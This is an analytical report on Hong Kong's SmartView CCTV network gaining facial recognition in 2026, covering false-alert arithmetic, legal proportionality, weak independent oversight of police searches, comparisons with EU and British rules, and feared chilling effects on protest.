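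This happens because sought people are so rare. If the same crowd contained twenty of them, most alerts would be correct, even with the same software. A lower error rate also raises the share of correct alerts. The last row of the table uses a rate of one false alert per 500,000 people, close to what London's Metropolitan Police reported from a trial in Croydon.

| Sought people among 100,000 | False alerts per passer-by | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
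|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |

The Croydon trial resembles SmartView more than most British uses do. British police usually work from vans, but in Croydon they fixed cameras to lampposts, ran them remotely and had officers on the street stop people. According to the Metropolitan Police, the system scanned almost half a million people over six months and produced "just one false alert". Statewatch could not check this, because the force had not released the full evaluation and answered a freedom of information request by pointing to an annual report due around October 2026.

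Older independent tests, published in 2023 by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, gave a less flattering result for the software the Met was then using. At the recommended setting, the software found 89 percent of the people on a watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. The rate in the invented example lies between these two. Longer lists produce more false matches because each extra face gives a stranger another chance to resemble someone.

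Hong Kong police may do better than this in a live search, since they say they enter one face at a time. In a search of recordings, the list is short but the crowd is enormous. If 1,000 cameras each filmed 10,000 faces a day, searching a month of footage for one man would take 300 million comparisons. The laboratory's figures imply about one error in 60 million comparisons, so the search would return around five strangers.

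The true number could be higher or lower. British watchlists generally consist of sharp, front-facing custody photographs, while a Hong Kong detective may have only a blurred frame from a shop camera. The errors would fall mainly on people who look like the suspect, and a lookalike who commutes past the same camera could set off an alert every morning. Sing Tao Daily reported that Chow refused to disclose technical details, so outsiders have no Hong Kong error rate to replace these guesses.

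The British arrest figures are another measure of how many people police scan for each result. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about 19,000 faces, according to a Guardian report that Statewatch quotes. For London, Statewatch gives 1.7 million scans and 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026, or one for about 39,000. The Met's own report for the year to September 2025 lists 962 arrests from about 3.1 million faces, or one for 3,300. That difference is too large to be chance, so the two London counts probably cover different deployments or kinds of arrest.

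Nobody can calculate a comparable ratio for Hong Kong until police publish the number of faces they scan. On any of the British figures, the software scans thousands of people who have done nothing wrong for each person police arrest. Whether that is too many depends on whom police arrest and what happens to everyone else's data. Arresting a violent offender whom police had sought for years justifies more scanning than arresting someone who missed a court date.

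In response to worries about errors, Hong Kong police say a match is only a lead, which officers will check by other means. This rule is sound and should catch most mistakes in an ordinary inquiry. A detective with five possible sightings can check travel records, clothing and alibis before knocking on anyone's door.

Human review protects people less in a live search, where an officer may have a minute to act before the person disappears into a station. The quickest check is then to stop the person and ask for an identity card, so reviewing a false match burdens an innocent passer-by. The software also picks out strangers because they look like the suspect, so they will look like him to the officer, or to a second machine, too.

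Better software will reduce these problems, and Statewatch expects objections based on inaccuracy and bias to become less convincing as it improves. Bias remains for now. The Met counted only ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, but eight of them involved Black people. Statewatch also quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, who wrote in 2020 about the effects of these systems on personal autonomy, democratic life and intimacy between people. Those effects don't depend on mistakes, and more accurate software would make it harder for someone to hide a visit to a clinic from police.

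### How the case would fare under Hong Kong's proportionality test

Hong Kong law protects privacy, but not absolutely. Article 29 of the Basic Law, the city's constitution, protects residents' homes from arbitrary or unlawful searches, and Article 30 protects their communications. Neither article fits facial recognition in public places very well. Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights more broadly forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy. It comes from an international covenant that Article 39 of the Basic Law keeps in force. Article 39 also requires any restriction of residents' rights to be "prescribed by law".

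The test for such restrictions comes from a 2016 Court of Final Appeal judgment in a case brought by Hysan, a property company that had challenged planning limits on its land in Causeway Bay and Wan Chai. The test has four steps. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be rationally connected to that aim, and go no further than is reasonably necessary to achieve it. It must also strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the loss to the individual. Earlier Hong Kong cases had generally applied only the first three steps.

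A judge would first have to accept that scanning a face in public interferes with privacy. English judges did so in Bridges, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, even though the system almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found the practice unlawful, mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, but did not find the practice disproportionate. Hong Kong judges often consult English decisions but do not have to follow them.

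SmartView would easily pass the first step, because catching criminals and finding missing people are legitimate aims. Courts would almost certainly accept national security and public order as legitimate aims too, although both are broad.

The requirement of a rational connection is not demanding either. Police only have to show that facial recognition can plausibly help, not that it works better than every alternative. The robbery arrest and the October search for the care home resident are probably enough. The government's lawyers would gain little by presenting the 2,831 arrests as results of facial recognition, given when those arrests were made.

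On necessity, several police rules count in the system's favour, including separate approval for each use and a requirement that the investigation need SmartView. According to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, police also say they based their procedures on an independent privacy impact assessment, a study of how a system will affect people's data. The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026) summarised the force's position as a promise to respect privacy rights when using the technology.

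A challenger would look for less intrusive measures that achieve nearly as much. Police could confine searches for suspects to serious offences. The European Union's 2024 law does this for live facial recognition, which police may use only to find certain missing people and victims, prevent imminent threats to life, and find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police could also delete the template of anyone who does not match, or put a sign on every connected mall camera. Even where a mall has its own CCTV notice, a sign would cost little and would not interfere with searches, so it is hard to see why police would need to leave it out.

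The outcome would also depend on how strictly the judges applied this step. In Hysan the court allowed a looser standard, under which a measure fails only if it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Judges use it mainly where they think the government is better placed to decide, as with social and economic policy. Government lawyers might argue that the same is true of policing and security. If the court agreed, most of the alternatives above would matter little.

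A fair balance would be easiest to show for a brief search on a few cameras for a missing person with dementia. The search could save a life, and passers-by would lose almost no privacy if the system discarded their templates. Searching selected footage for a robbery or assault suspect would probably strike a fair balance too. Keeping a record of everyone's movements for 180 days would be much harder to defend, because most of them would be under no suspicion and police would be keeping their data only in case it became useful. The strong justification that the Privacy Commissioner's office asks for would then have to cover every passer-by recorded, and the crime figures published so far cannot provide it.

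## Police powers without an independent check

Hong Kong judges can apply the proportionality test only when somebody brings a case, and people police search for with SmartView will seldom find out. Misuse is more likely to surface if someone outside the force can inspect police records. On 3 October 2025, Eric Lai told AFP that independent watchdogs had not been overseeing the Hong Kong police effectively.

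### Lai's argument, a year later

Lai also said that the city had no clear rules on how law enforcement agencies use AI. He concluded from these two points that existing law might not be enough to stop police from abusing AI surveillance. He also questioned whether officials properly considered human rights when buying such systems, according to an AFP report carried by the Jamaica Observer.

Lai's argument concerns what would happen if police broke one of their promises, so it would hold even if they kept them all. He did not allege that they had misused the cameras. To answer him, the government has to show that someone outside the force checks it effectively, or that its internal controls make an outside check unnecessary.

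The premise about rules is weaker now that police have described rules on access, approval and retention. But police wrote the rules themselves and have described them only in briefings and statements, so they can change them without asking the legislature or telling the public. According to The Standard, Chow said in February 2026 that police were still working on the legal framework. Press accounts of the November briefing mention no new law or statutory code, so police seem to have decided that existing law was enough.

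Every control that police described in November consists of officers checking other officers. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest suggested asking whether any body outside the force reviews the usage records, and police have not named one.

Lai's doubt about procurement needs separate evidence, since a government could buy carefully even if its police had no strong watchdog. In the February 2026 funding paper, the Security Bureau and police proposed "direct engagement", in which a department approaches a supplier of its choice instead of inviting open bids. They justified this to the Legislative Council by citing geopolitical risk, a stable supply chain, information security and compatibility with the first phase, all of which concern risks to the system rather than to the people it films.

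The paper mentions privacy only once, in its budget annex, where a HK$90.9 million line for "others" covers a privacy impact assessment, security audits, site supervision and testing. Such an assessment is a form of due diligence, so Lai's doubt is only partly borne out. A human rights review would normally also examine where else the supplier's products are in use and whether police could use the system against lawful activity. The paper does not address either point.

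### What an inspector's approval can prevent

Under the rules police have described, a constable who wanted to use SmartView to find out where his former girlfriend spends her evenings would need a designated post, a case that required the system and an inspector's approval. The search would also be logged. These rules should stop most private misuse. He would have a better chance if he added her photograph to a genuine investigation, because the inspector would have to know the case well to notice.

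An inspector's approval offers much less protection against a search that the force itself wants. The inspector belongs to the same organisation as the applicant, hears only the police side and depends on senior officers for promotion. Inspector is also a fairly junior rank, which recruits can enter directly on probation. If a commander wanted to know who had been visiting a particular bookshop, the inspector would have to refuse a superior to block the search.

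Even a conscientious inspector can only apply the force's own criteria, and SmartView's official purposes include aims as broad as safeguarding national security. A search that met those criteria would be logged as properly approved and would pass a later compliance review, even if an outsider might find it troubling.

The force has not answered Lai by name. Its general reply, in the statement that Zhao reported, cites limited access, supervisors' approval, logs, compliance reviews and existing privacy law. The log is the strongest part of this reply because it can record the face, officer and time involved in each search, whereas an officer who scrolled through footage by hand might leave no record of whom he was looking for. An independent auditor could pick a hundred entries at random and ask for the case file behind each, but police have not said that anyone outside the force will see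 the log.

### What the Privacy Commissioner can order

The Privacy Commissioner, Ada Chung Lai-ling, is the best candidate for that job. She does not have to wait for a complaint, and at Laguna City she opened a compliance check on her own initiative. In a compliance check, her office asks an organisation for information to see whether it is obeying the law. According to the Chinese edition of the Laguna City digest, she can move on to an investigation if she receives a complaint or has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. She can also inspect an organisation's data system without suspecting a breach, and publish recommendations.

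If an investigation finds a breach, the Commissioner can serve an enforcement notice. The Hong Kong Government's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (2022), as it stood that October, allows such a notice to order an organisation to stop a practice. The organisation has 14 days to appeal to the Administrative Appeals Board and normally need not comply while the appeal is pending, though in urgent cases the Commissioner can require action after seven days. Ignoring a notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. In principle, she could order police to delete the facial recognition data of everyone they were not looking for.

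The ordinance exempts some data held or used for fighting crime or protecting Hong Kong's security from only two of its six data protection principles. These are the third, which restricts new uses of data, and the sixth, which gives people access to their own data, according to *Table 1*, a list from the Commissioner's office (PCPD). The exemptions apply only where obeying the principle would be likely to harm police work or security. Police still have to collect no more data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and store it securely.

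They also have to follow the fifth principle, which requires an organisation to let people find out what kinds of personal data it holds and what it mainly uses them for. Neither exemption removes this duty, so the public has a good argument for being told whose data the 180-day records contain.

The exemption from the third principle matters most for shopping malls. It allows police to use a mall's security footage to investigate a crime even if the mall collected it for another purpose, but it depends on showing that obeying the principle would be likely to hinder police work. A request for an hour of footage after a theft fits the exemption more clearly than a permanent link carrying pictures of every shopper. A mall that told visitors about the link could argue that police use was one of its original purposes, which would give its owner a legal reason to put up the signs that police have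 left optional.

When people ask for their own data, police can withhold a copy, and can also refuse to say whether they hold any if answering would be likely to cause harm. People can complain to the Commissioner, but if she finds that an exemption made the practice lawful, and explaining this would harm the interest the exemption protects, she tells them only that she is satisfied there was no breach. They may never learn whether police searched for them under an exemption or did not search for them at all.

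The security exemption limits the Commissioner's power most. The ordinance lets the Chief Executive or the Chief Secretary, the city's two most senior officials, certify that data is exempt for reasons of security, defence or international relations. They can also use the certificate to bar her from inspecting or investigating. No press account suggests that either has done this for SmartView. But police list national security first among the programme's purposes, so officials could readily seek to justify a certificate for some SmartView data. The crime exemption contains no such power, so she can more easily examine an ordinary robbery search than a national security one.

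### What her office has said about SmartView

In June 2025 police said they would seek advice on SmartView from the Department of Justice and the Commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police are integrating CCTV with Beijing's Sharp Eyes project*. When AFP asked the Commissioner's office on 3 October 2025 whether anyone had consulted it about expanding the cameras, it declined to say.

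Thirteen months later, the broadcaster i-CABLE quoted a police officer as saying the Commissioner had told police there was "absolutely no problem, legally or in terms of regulation", as translated in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. The officer was talking about connecting malls to the network and did not say she had approved facial recognition. Police also said they had drawn up their operating procedures after communicating with her office, but that does not reveal what advice it gave.

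The anoni.net volunteers found no statement from the office itself, but they could not load the press release page on its website and might have missed one. Still, the office publicised its check of a single housing estate that same month. If it has an opinion on a citywide police network, publishing that opinion would be useful. If the officer's account is accurate, anyone who complained about the mall links would also be asking the Commissioner to investigate an arrangement she had already cleared in private.

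Before the activation, the Hong Kong Police Force said on its SmartView page that it had commissioned an independent consultancy to assess the privacy impact of installing cameras in public places. The page does not name the consultancy or give its findings, and an assessment of cameras may not have covered facial recognition. In November police said that an independent assessment had shaped their procedures, and am730 reported that a third party had reviewed the mall arrangement. Until police publish these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the consultants examined the 180-day records or what they recommended.

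The Commissioner also has much other work. PCPD's *Reporting to Legislative Council* (2026) says her office received 4,228 complaints in 2025, 23 percent more than the year before. It names data security as a focus for the coming year and does not mention SmartView. A second PCPD *Reporting to Legislative Council* (2026) records that she told lawmakers in April 2026 that her office had stepped up its compliance checks, investigations and inspections. Inspecting the SmartView logs would fall well within that programme, unless a certificate prevented it.

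### Complaints, courts and lawmakers

Someone who believes an officer has wronged them can go to the Complaints Against Police Office, which is part of the force. The Independent Police Complaints Council, whose members the Chief Executive appoints, reviews that office's investigations. The council can demand information from the police, interview people and recommend changes, but it cannot investigate complaints itself or discipline officers. During the 2019 protests, it recruited foreign policing experts to advise on its study of the unrest. The experts concluded that the council lacked the powers and investigative capacity for the task, and stepped aside that December. Their conclusion supports Lai's first premise, at least for serious cases.

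A more basic difficulty with SmartView is that the council mainly handles complaints from people directly affected by police conduct, or from their representatives. A commuter whom officers stopped because of a false match could complain, but a woman whose movements an officer had traced from a desk would have no reason to unless she found out.

Judges have stronger powers and can declare a police practice unlawful, exclude evidence from a trial and award compensation for breaches of the privacy law. But a criminal court hears only cases that end in charges, and prosecutors may present the footage without saying much about how officers found it. A judicial review of the whole system would not require proof that police had searched for a particular person. Someone who walked past the cameras every day might have enough of a stake to apply for one. They would need the court's permission, generally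 have to apply within three months, and risk paying the government's costs if they lost.

Lawmakers could have intervened more easily, because police needed them to approve funding. The Legislative Council has panels that monitor policy and a Finance Committee that approves spending, and it can appoint a select committee to study a subject in depth. Lawmakers do sometimes get information by asking questions. When the lawmaker Benson Luk Hon-man asked whether the cameras would get facial recognition, apparently at the meeting of 3 October 2025, Tang confirmed that police were researching it, according to The Standard's *Police consider facial recognition technology in expanding surveillance network*.

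According to the Hong Kong Government (2026), members of the security panel visited the force's Identification Bureau in March 2026 and encouraged police to keep using technology against crime. Ten days later the Finance Committee approved SmartView's funding. TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026) reports that members worried about the cost, including about HK$26 million a year for staff, and about whether the AI software would soon become outdated. The government replied that the system's value should not be "purely measured in monetary terms".

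TVB's short report doesn't mention anyone asking who would check the police, though someone may have. The committee could have required published rules or a yearly count of searches as a condition of its approval. The money covers setting up the network until 2031-32, so lawmakers may not have as much leverage again for years.

### Why the covert surveillance law probably does not apply

Hong Kong already has outside checks on some police surveillance because a court rejected internal rules. In 2005 the Chief Executive issued an executive order to govern covert surveillance. In February 2006 a judge held that the order was merely administrative and did not provide the "legal procedures" that Article 30 of the Basic Law requires before officials may examine private communications. The legislature passed the Interception of Communications and Surveillance Ordinance that August.

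Under this law, a judge has to approve the most intrusive surveillance, such as planting a bug in a home, while a senior officer can approve less intrusive kinds. A current or former judge reviews whether agencies comply and reports every year. Since 2020, national security cases have followed separate rules, under which the Chief Executive replaces the approving judge.

Police almost certainly do not need authorisation under the covert surveillance law to follow a suspect from street to street through SmartView, even though he will not know that officers are tracking his face. The law covers only situations in which a person can reasonably expect privacy, and it expressly excludes what people do in a public place, apart from words they speak, write or read there. Police might therefore need authorisation to zoom in on the messages on a suspect's phone.

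Lawmakers wrote that exclusion long before facial recognition made it easy to trace people across the city, and this change weakens the reasoning behind it. A challenger could argue this in court, but would be asking a judge to read the law against its plain wording. It would be simpler for the legislature to amend the law.

The 2006 ruling gives some support to critics who object that SmartView runs on internal guidelines. Hong Kong courts take the Basic Law's phrase "prescribed by law" to mean rules that people can find and understand. Guidelines that nobody outside the force has seen may not qualify. But the ruling concerned communications, which the Basic Law protects more specifically than movements in the street.

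### How the EU and Britain authorise facial recognition

European and British rules show what an independent check might look like, and how much police can do without one.

| System | Who approves a use | Urgent cases | Checks outside the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartView facial recognition | Inspector or above | Police have described no separate rule | None described for individual uses |
| Hong Kong covert surveillance (ordinary crime) | Judge, or a senior officer for less intrusive kinds | Head of the agency approves the most intrusive kinds; officers ask a judge to confirm within 48 hours | Current or former judge reviews compliance |
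| Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act | Judge or independent authority | Police may start first and apply within 24 hours | Police notify regulators of each use |
| Live facial recognition in Britain | Usually a superintendent | Inspector | Data protection regulator and courts, but nobody outside approves a deployment |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition, with some exceptions, since February 2025. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions. If police start using it in an urgent case and the judge or authority then refuses their request, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

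The Act is looser on searches of recordings, for which police need approval within 48 hours from a judicial or administrative authority. They need no approval for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include this rule. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, so European law has a gap there, as Hong Kong's does.

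Britain's system is closer to Hong Kong's, because its police also approve their own deployments. The approving officer is usually more senior than a Hong Kong inspector, but one approval can cover a deployment with a watchlist of thousands of people. Hong Kong police say each of their approvals covers a single use.

In December 2025 the British government opened a consultation on a new legal framework for facial recognition. Asress Gikay, who teaches AI law at Brunel University of London, strongly supported police use of the technology in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026). Gikay argued that bans or moratoria would have prevented more than 900 arrests by London's police in a single year, and accused some campaigners of promoting unworkable restrictions. But Gikay also proposed a new body to set and enforce standards, a single place for complaints,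 and independent approval for deployments that need closer scrutiny. These remain proposals, but they show that people who support the technology can also want an outside check on its use.

Gikay also recommended stricter approval rules for searches of databases that do not belong to law enforcement. This recommendation is relevant to Normann Witzleb's unanswered question about which image databases Hong Kong police may use.

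Speed is the best practical argument for internal approval, but the EU's 24-hour rule largely answers it. Waiting for a judge could have delayed the October search for the missing care home resident, but under the EU rule officers could have started at once and sought approval afterwards. A reviewer could deal with a missing person case in a few minutes the next morning. A search for everyone who visited a certain address over the past six months is seldom so urgent, and a judge could review it before police began.

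## The feared chilling effect on protest and speech

People may change what they do because police could search for them, even if they never find out whether police have. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or assembly because they fear that someone is watching and will punish them later. Surveillance can also affect how people take part and how freely they speak, as the European Union argued in *HRC62* (2026), a statement to the UN Human Rights Council.

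Suppose a nurse wants to join a march about hospital staffing. If police ban the march, she can read the order and perhaps challenge it. If they arrest her on the march, a court may hear her case. But if she stays at home because a camera on the route might record her face, there is no order or arrest for her to challenge. The camera may also keep a burglar at home, but police are entitled to deter him because he has no right to commit burglary.

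In Hong Kong the line between deterring lawful speech and deterring crime is less clear, because sedition is a broad offence and people can't always tell in advance which slogans would break the law. Someone who drops a lawful slogan to be safe is experiencing a chilling effect, even if a prosecutor would have ignored it.

### Who has made the argument

On 16 November 2026, ANP warned about the suppression of dissent without naming a source. The people who have made this argument under their own names did so well before the activation.

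In February 2024, Radio Free Asia (2024), a US government-funded broadcaster, quoted three critics of the first 2,000 cameras. Ted Hui, a former pro-democracy lawmaker who lives in exile, expected police to put cameras at old protest sites such as Victoria Park and the government headquarters. He worried most about cameras outside courts during political trials, where police could record who turned up and "settle scores later on". Alric Lee of the Japan Hong Kong Democracy Alliance thought facial recognition in railway stations would let police pick out key figures without needing the manpower to follow everyone. Shih Chien-yu, a Taiwanese national security researcher, called the cameras a symbolic warning to Hong Kongers not to resist or speak out.

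Shih came closest to describing a chilling effect and treated it as the intended message. Hui and Lee predicted retaliation and prosecutions, which would give people a reason to stay away from protests.

Samantha Hoffman made the argument more directly in October 2024, in a remark about people who feel watched. Yeung reported that even Normann Witzleb, who was more cautious, agreed that more cameras and facial recognition might make Hong Kongers feel less free.

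The argument is that people will stay away from gatherings, even lawful ones, because police can identify them there, they know it, and they expect to be punished. If any of these three things is untrue, the cameras will deter few people.

### Masks and lampposts in 2019

In 2019, fear of identification changed what protesters wore more than whether they came. By late August, police had arrested roughly 700 people, and demonstrators were covering their faces to protect against tear gas and avoid recognition, according to CNN's *Why protests are becoming increasingly faceless* (2019). Privacy International noted in *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters* that police could identify someone from footage and make the arrest later, so a large crowd protected people only for the day.

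Before a march in Kwun Tong, a protester whom Bloomberg Businessweek's Chinese edition called V.S. pulled a dark green hood over his whole face and stuck film over his goggles to hide his eyes. He put on long sleeves and builder's gloves, and wrapped his shoes and backpack in silver tape. After the march, he and others attacked the smart lampposts on a road in Kowloon Bay.

The city had about 50 of these lampposts, all newly installed. Nicholas Yang, then the innovation secretary, told CNN (2019) that the fear of surveillance was a "misunderstanding" because the system anonymised its data and immediately deleted the raw version. He was describing what the lampposts did at the time, whereas Joshua Wong and other protesters were asking what officials might add later. Yang may have been entirely truthful in 2019, but some smart lampposts now carry SmartView cameras, which gives people who remember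 his assurance a reason to doubt future ones.

On 4 October 2019 the government used a colonial-era emergency law to ban face coverings at public gatherings from the following day, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a HK$25,000 fine. The ban covered police-authorised marches as well as unlawful ones, though people could plead a reasonable excuse such as health, religion or work. Fortune (2019) reported on 4 October that protesters saw masks as a necessary tool against Beijing's surveillance, while the government and its supporters saw a struggle to restore order.

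The Court of First Instance struck down the ban that November. In April 2020 the Court of Appeal restored it for unlawful and unauthorised gatherings only. On 21 December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal upheld it for lawful gatherings too. The judges reasoned that peaceful marches had often turned violent and that masks emboldened lawbreakers by letting them act with apparent impunity.

That reasoning and the case against SmartView both assume that people behave differently when others can identify them. The judges had violence in mind, but a peaceful marcher with an unpopular cause and a nervous employer also has reason to fear being identified. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant behind Hong Kong's Bill of Rights, had written earlier in 2020, in General Comment 37, that masks can protect peaceful protesters from reprisals and new surveillance technology, and that states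 should allow anonymity unless a person's conduct gives grounds for arrest. Hong Kong courts do not have to follow the committee.

The mask ban left people free to march with their faces uncovered. An unmasked stranger in a crowd of thousands was still fairly anonymous in 2019, but is less so in 2026. Anyone who challenged a mask ban again could ask the court to consider that difference.

### Can police identify a protester?

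Officers can use SmartView to look for a known person in footage of a rally. To identify an unknown face, they would have to compare it with named photographs, and police have not specified which photo collections they may use. Even without such a collection, officers could follow an unidentified person from camera to camera until they reached a block of flats or a workplace.

Masks make facial recognition harder. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 89 algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. The best algorithms failed to match a masked face with an unmasked photograph of the same person about 5 percent of the time, up from 0.3 percent without a mask. Many otherwise competent ones failed 20 to 50 percent of the time. All 89 predated the pandemic, and later software did better.

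On 14 November 2026, Chow claimed that police can cope with any disguise, Sing Tao Daily reported. That could be true even if the software cannot recognise a masked face, because officers can also follow distinctive clothing or find the moment when a suspect takes the mask off. V.S. taped over his shoes, seemingly because he expected police to track him by his clothing.

Chow was answering a question about criminals, but the nurse will have heard the answer too. Because he withheld the technical details, she can't judge how much a mask would protect her. If she believes him, his answer may discourage her even if he exaggerated.

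Police rules offer protesters some protection. Officers need a case that requires SmartView, and a peaceful, authorised march should not provide one. However, the network's stated purposes include national security and public order, so a single thrown bottle or suspect banner might be enough to open an investigation. Police also keep footage for weeks, so they could search footage of a march days later even if it drew no police interest at the time.

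### Do people know, and what do they expect?

Many residents probably know about the facial recognition, since Chow announced the date in advance and the local press covered it widely, but they are less likely to know where it is running. People who cannot tell whether a camera is matching faces may assume that it is, so uncertainty could extend the chilling effect well beyond the cameras that do. It could also weaken the effect, because people soon stop noticing a camera that never seems to affect them.

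There is more evidence for the expectation of punishment. Amnesty International examined national security cases from July 2020 to June 2025 and judged that 85 percent involved legitimate expression that should never have been a crime, according to CIVICUS (2026), an international alliance of civil society groups. The government would dispute that judgment. Amnesty's figures on detention depend less on opinion. Courts refused bail in 89 percent of cases, and defendants spent an average of 11 months in custody before trial. Even people who expect to be acquitted might avoid a march because a charge could mean months in detention.

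In June 2026 the government gave the Chief Executive power to designate any criminal act a national security case, Human Rights Watch reported. The stricter bail rules for such cases could therefore apply to an ordinary public order charge.

These facts suggest that people fear being caught near something the authorities dislike, though they do not show police punishing people merely for attending an authorised march. On 4 June 2023, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, officers on the spot took 23 people to police stations from the area around Victoria Park, where the city used to hold an annual vigil. SmartView did not yet exist.

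### Do they stay away?

The 2019 protests are evidence that cameras do not always deter people from protesting. Police estimated that the 16 June march drew 338,000 people at its peak, and the organisers claimed almost two million, although many marchers already feared being identified. But the size of the crowds gave protesters some safety, and Hong Kong did not yet have a national security law.

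Mass protest ended well before SmartView began in 2024, so the cameras cannot have caused that, but they could make a revival less likely. They could also discourage smaller things that people still do, such as queuing for a seat at a political trial, visiting a bookshop that sells opposition memoirs or leaving flowers at the site of a fire. These losses would be hard to notice, because observers would see only the people who came.

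### Evidence from other places

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in mainland China. They identified 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of the technology. Local governments bought more of it in the quarter after unrest.

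The software's effect on protest was difficult to measure because places that buy it tend to have unrest, so a simple comparison could make it appear to cause protests. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest produced less additional unrest in places that had invested more in facial recognition. They inferred that the technology suppressed unrest, but acknowledged that they could not estimate the effect directly.

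The result makes the fear about SmartView more plausible, but it does not isolate a chilling effect. Incidents could have fallen because people were afraid to come out, or because police found and detained organisers first. "Unrest" can also include riots, which any government may try to prevent. News databases miss events that censors keep out of the press, and officials who buy better cameras may also get better at hiding unrest.

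Interviews can reveal reasons that incident counts don't record. In April 2026 Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, published a study with the British academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, based on testimony from 152 activists. It concluded that digital surveillance had become a threat to democracy as a whole, rather than a measure against particular people, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Some of the people Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed in Uganda and Zimbabwe for a 2024 article said they avoided other activists as well as watching their own words. This can damage a movement even if nobody in it stops speaking.

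Testimony from 152 activists describes in detail how fear works, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the public stays at home. People who agree to talk to a UN study have not been completely silenced, and those who gave up politics years ago are harder to find. Digital surveillance also covers much more than cameras. Romero (2026) recalled in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* that, from the time she took the post in 2024, she heard about governments bugging activists' phones. Someone whose phone has been bugged has reason to fear for private messages and contacts, and may worry about that far more than about a camera on a lamppost.

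In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about air strikes and reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The chilling effect may therefore extend to people who support the police. But the participants risked little more than disapproval, and Stoycheff measured willingness to post, not attendance at a march.

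Closer evidence may soon come from Britain, where police used live facial recognition around protests on 16 May 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had predicted that it would "put many people off expressing their views", in its *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026). Researchers could compare turnout at similar British protests with and without the technology, and organisers and marchers there can talk about their reasons more freely than in Hong Kong.

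### A lone protester on the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights considered facial recognition and protest in Glukhin v Russia, decided on 4 July 2023. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and arrested him in the metro a week after his journey. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.

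A Russian court fined a solo protester 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object". The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to free expression and private life. The judges saw no pressing need to use technology as intrusive as facial recognition on him, because he had been peaceful and had endangered nobody. They also said that using it to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on others.

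Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition. The judges inferred it because police had identified him quickly, there was no other explanation, and Russia did not expressly deny it. A Hong Kong protester might need a court to make a similar inference, because police can refuse to say whether they hold someone's data.

The judgment does not bind Hong Kong, although Hong Kong judges often look at Strasbourg cases when they interpret similar rights. It also did not forbid facial recognition in policing, since the court accepted that modern technology helps against serious crime. It would be of little help to a protester who threw a petrol bomb. It would be most relevant if Hong Kong police used SmartView to trace someone like Glukhin over a minor offence, but no published account describes them doing so.

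### The replies from Chow and Tang

Chow replied two days before the activation that facial recognition protects law-abiding citizens and keeps watch on people who attempt crimes. He has a point about victims, since someone who has been robbed gains from a quick arrest. A peaceful marcher may also feel safer if police can find a person who attacks the march.

But as an answer to the chilling effect, it assumes what critics dispute. The nurse is law-abiding, but she may still doubt that police will always see her that way, and sedition is defined broadly enough to give her some reason to. Chow could reassure her more by promising that officers will never run a search on a peaceful assembly unless they suspect a particular person of a serious offence. It would be easier to hold police to a published rule than to a description of the people whom the system protects.

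In mid-2024, more than two years before the activation, an interviewer asked Security Secretary Chris Tang whether the lack of demonstrations reflected shrinking freedom. He replied that the authorities had not rejected any protest applications since 2022, The Standard reported. He also said that the number of protests was a poor measure of freedom and that people had many other ways to express their opinions.

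Tang's statement answers the charge that police ban protests. Under Hong Kong law, organisers must notify police a week before a march of more than 30 people or a meeting of more than 50, and police may object or set conditions. A record of no refusals is good evidence that police did not use formal objections to stop the marches that organisers proposed. It does not show whether people were too afraid to propose others. A severe chilling effect would also produce no refusals, because police would receive few applications and have no need to refuse them.

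Two events from March 2023 show that protests can be cancelled or tightly restricted even when police permit them. Police allowed a women workers' group to march for International Women's Day, but the group cancelled the night before without giving a reason. The League of Social Democrats, a pro-democracy party, said national security police had warned its members not to go. Later that month, residents marched against land reclamation in Tseung Kwan O. Police limited the march to 100 people, kept them inside a moving cordon and made them wear numbered tags round their necks, which could have deterred people who feared being identified, even without facial recognition.

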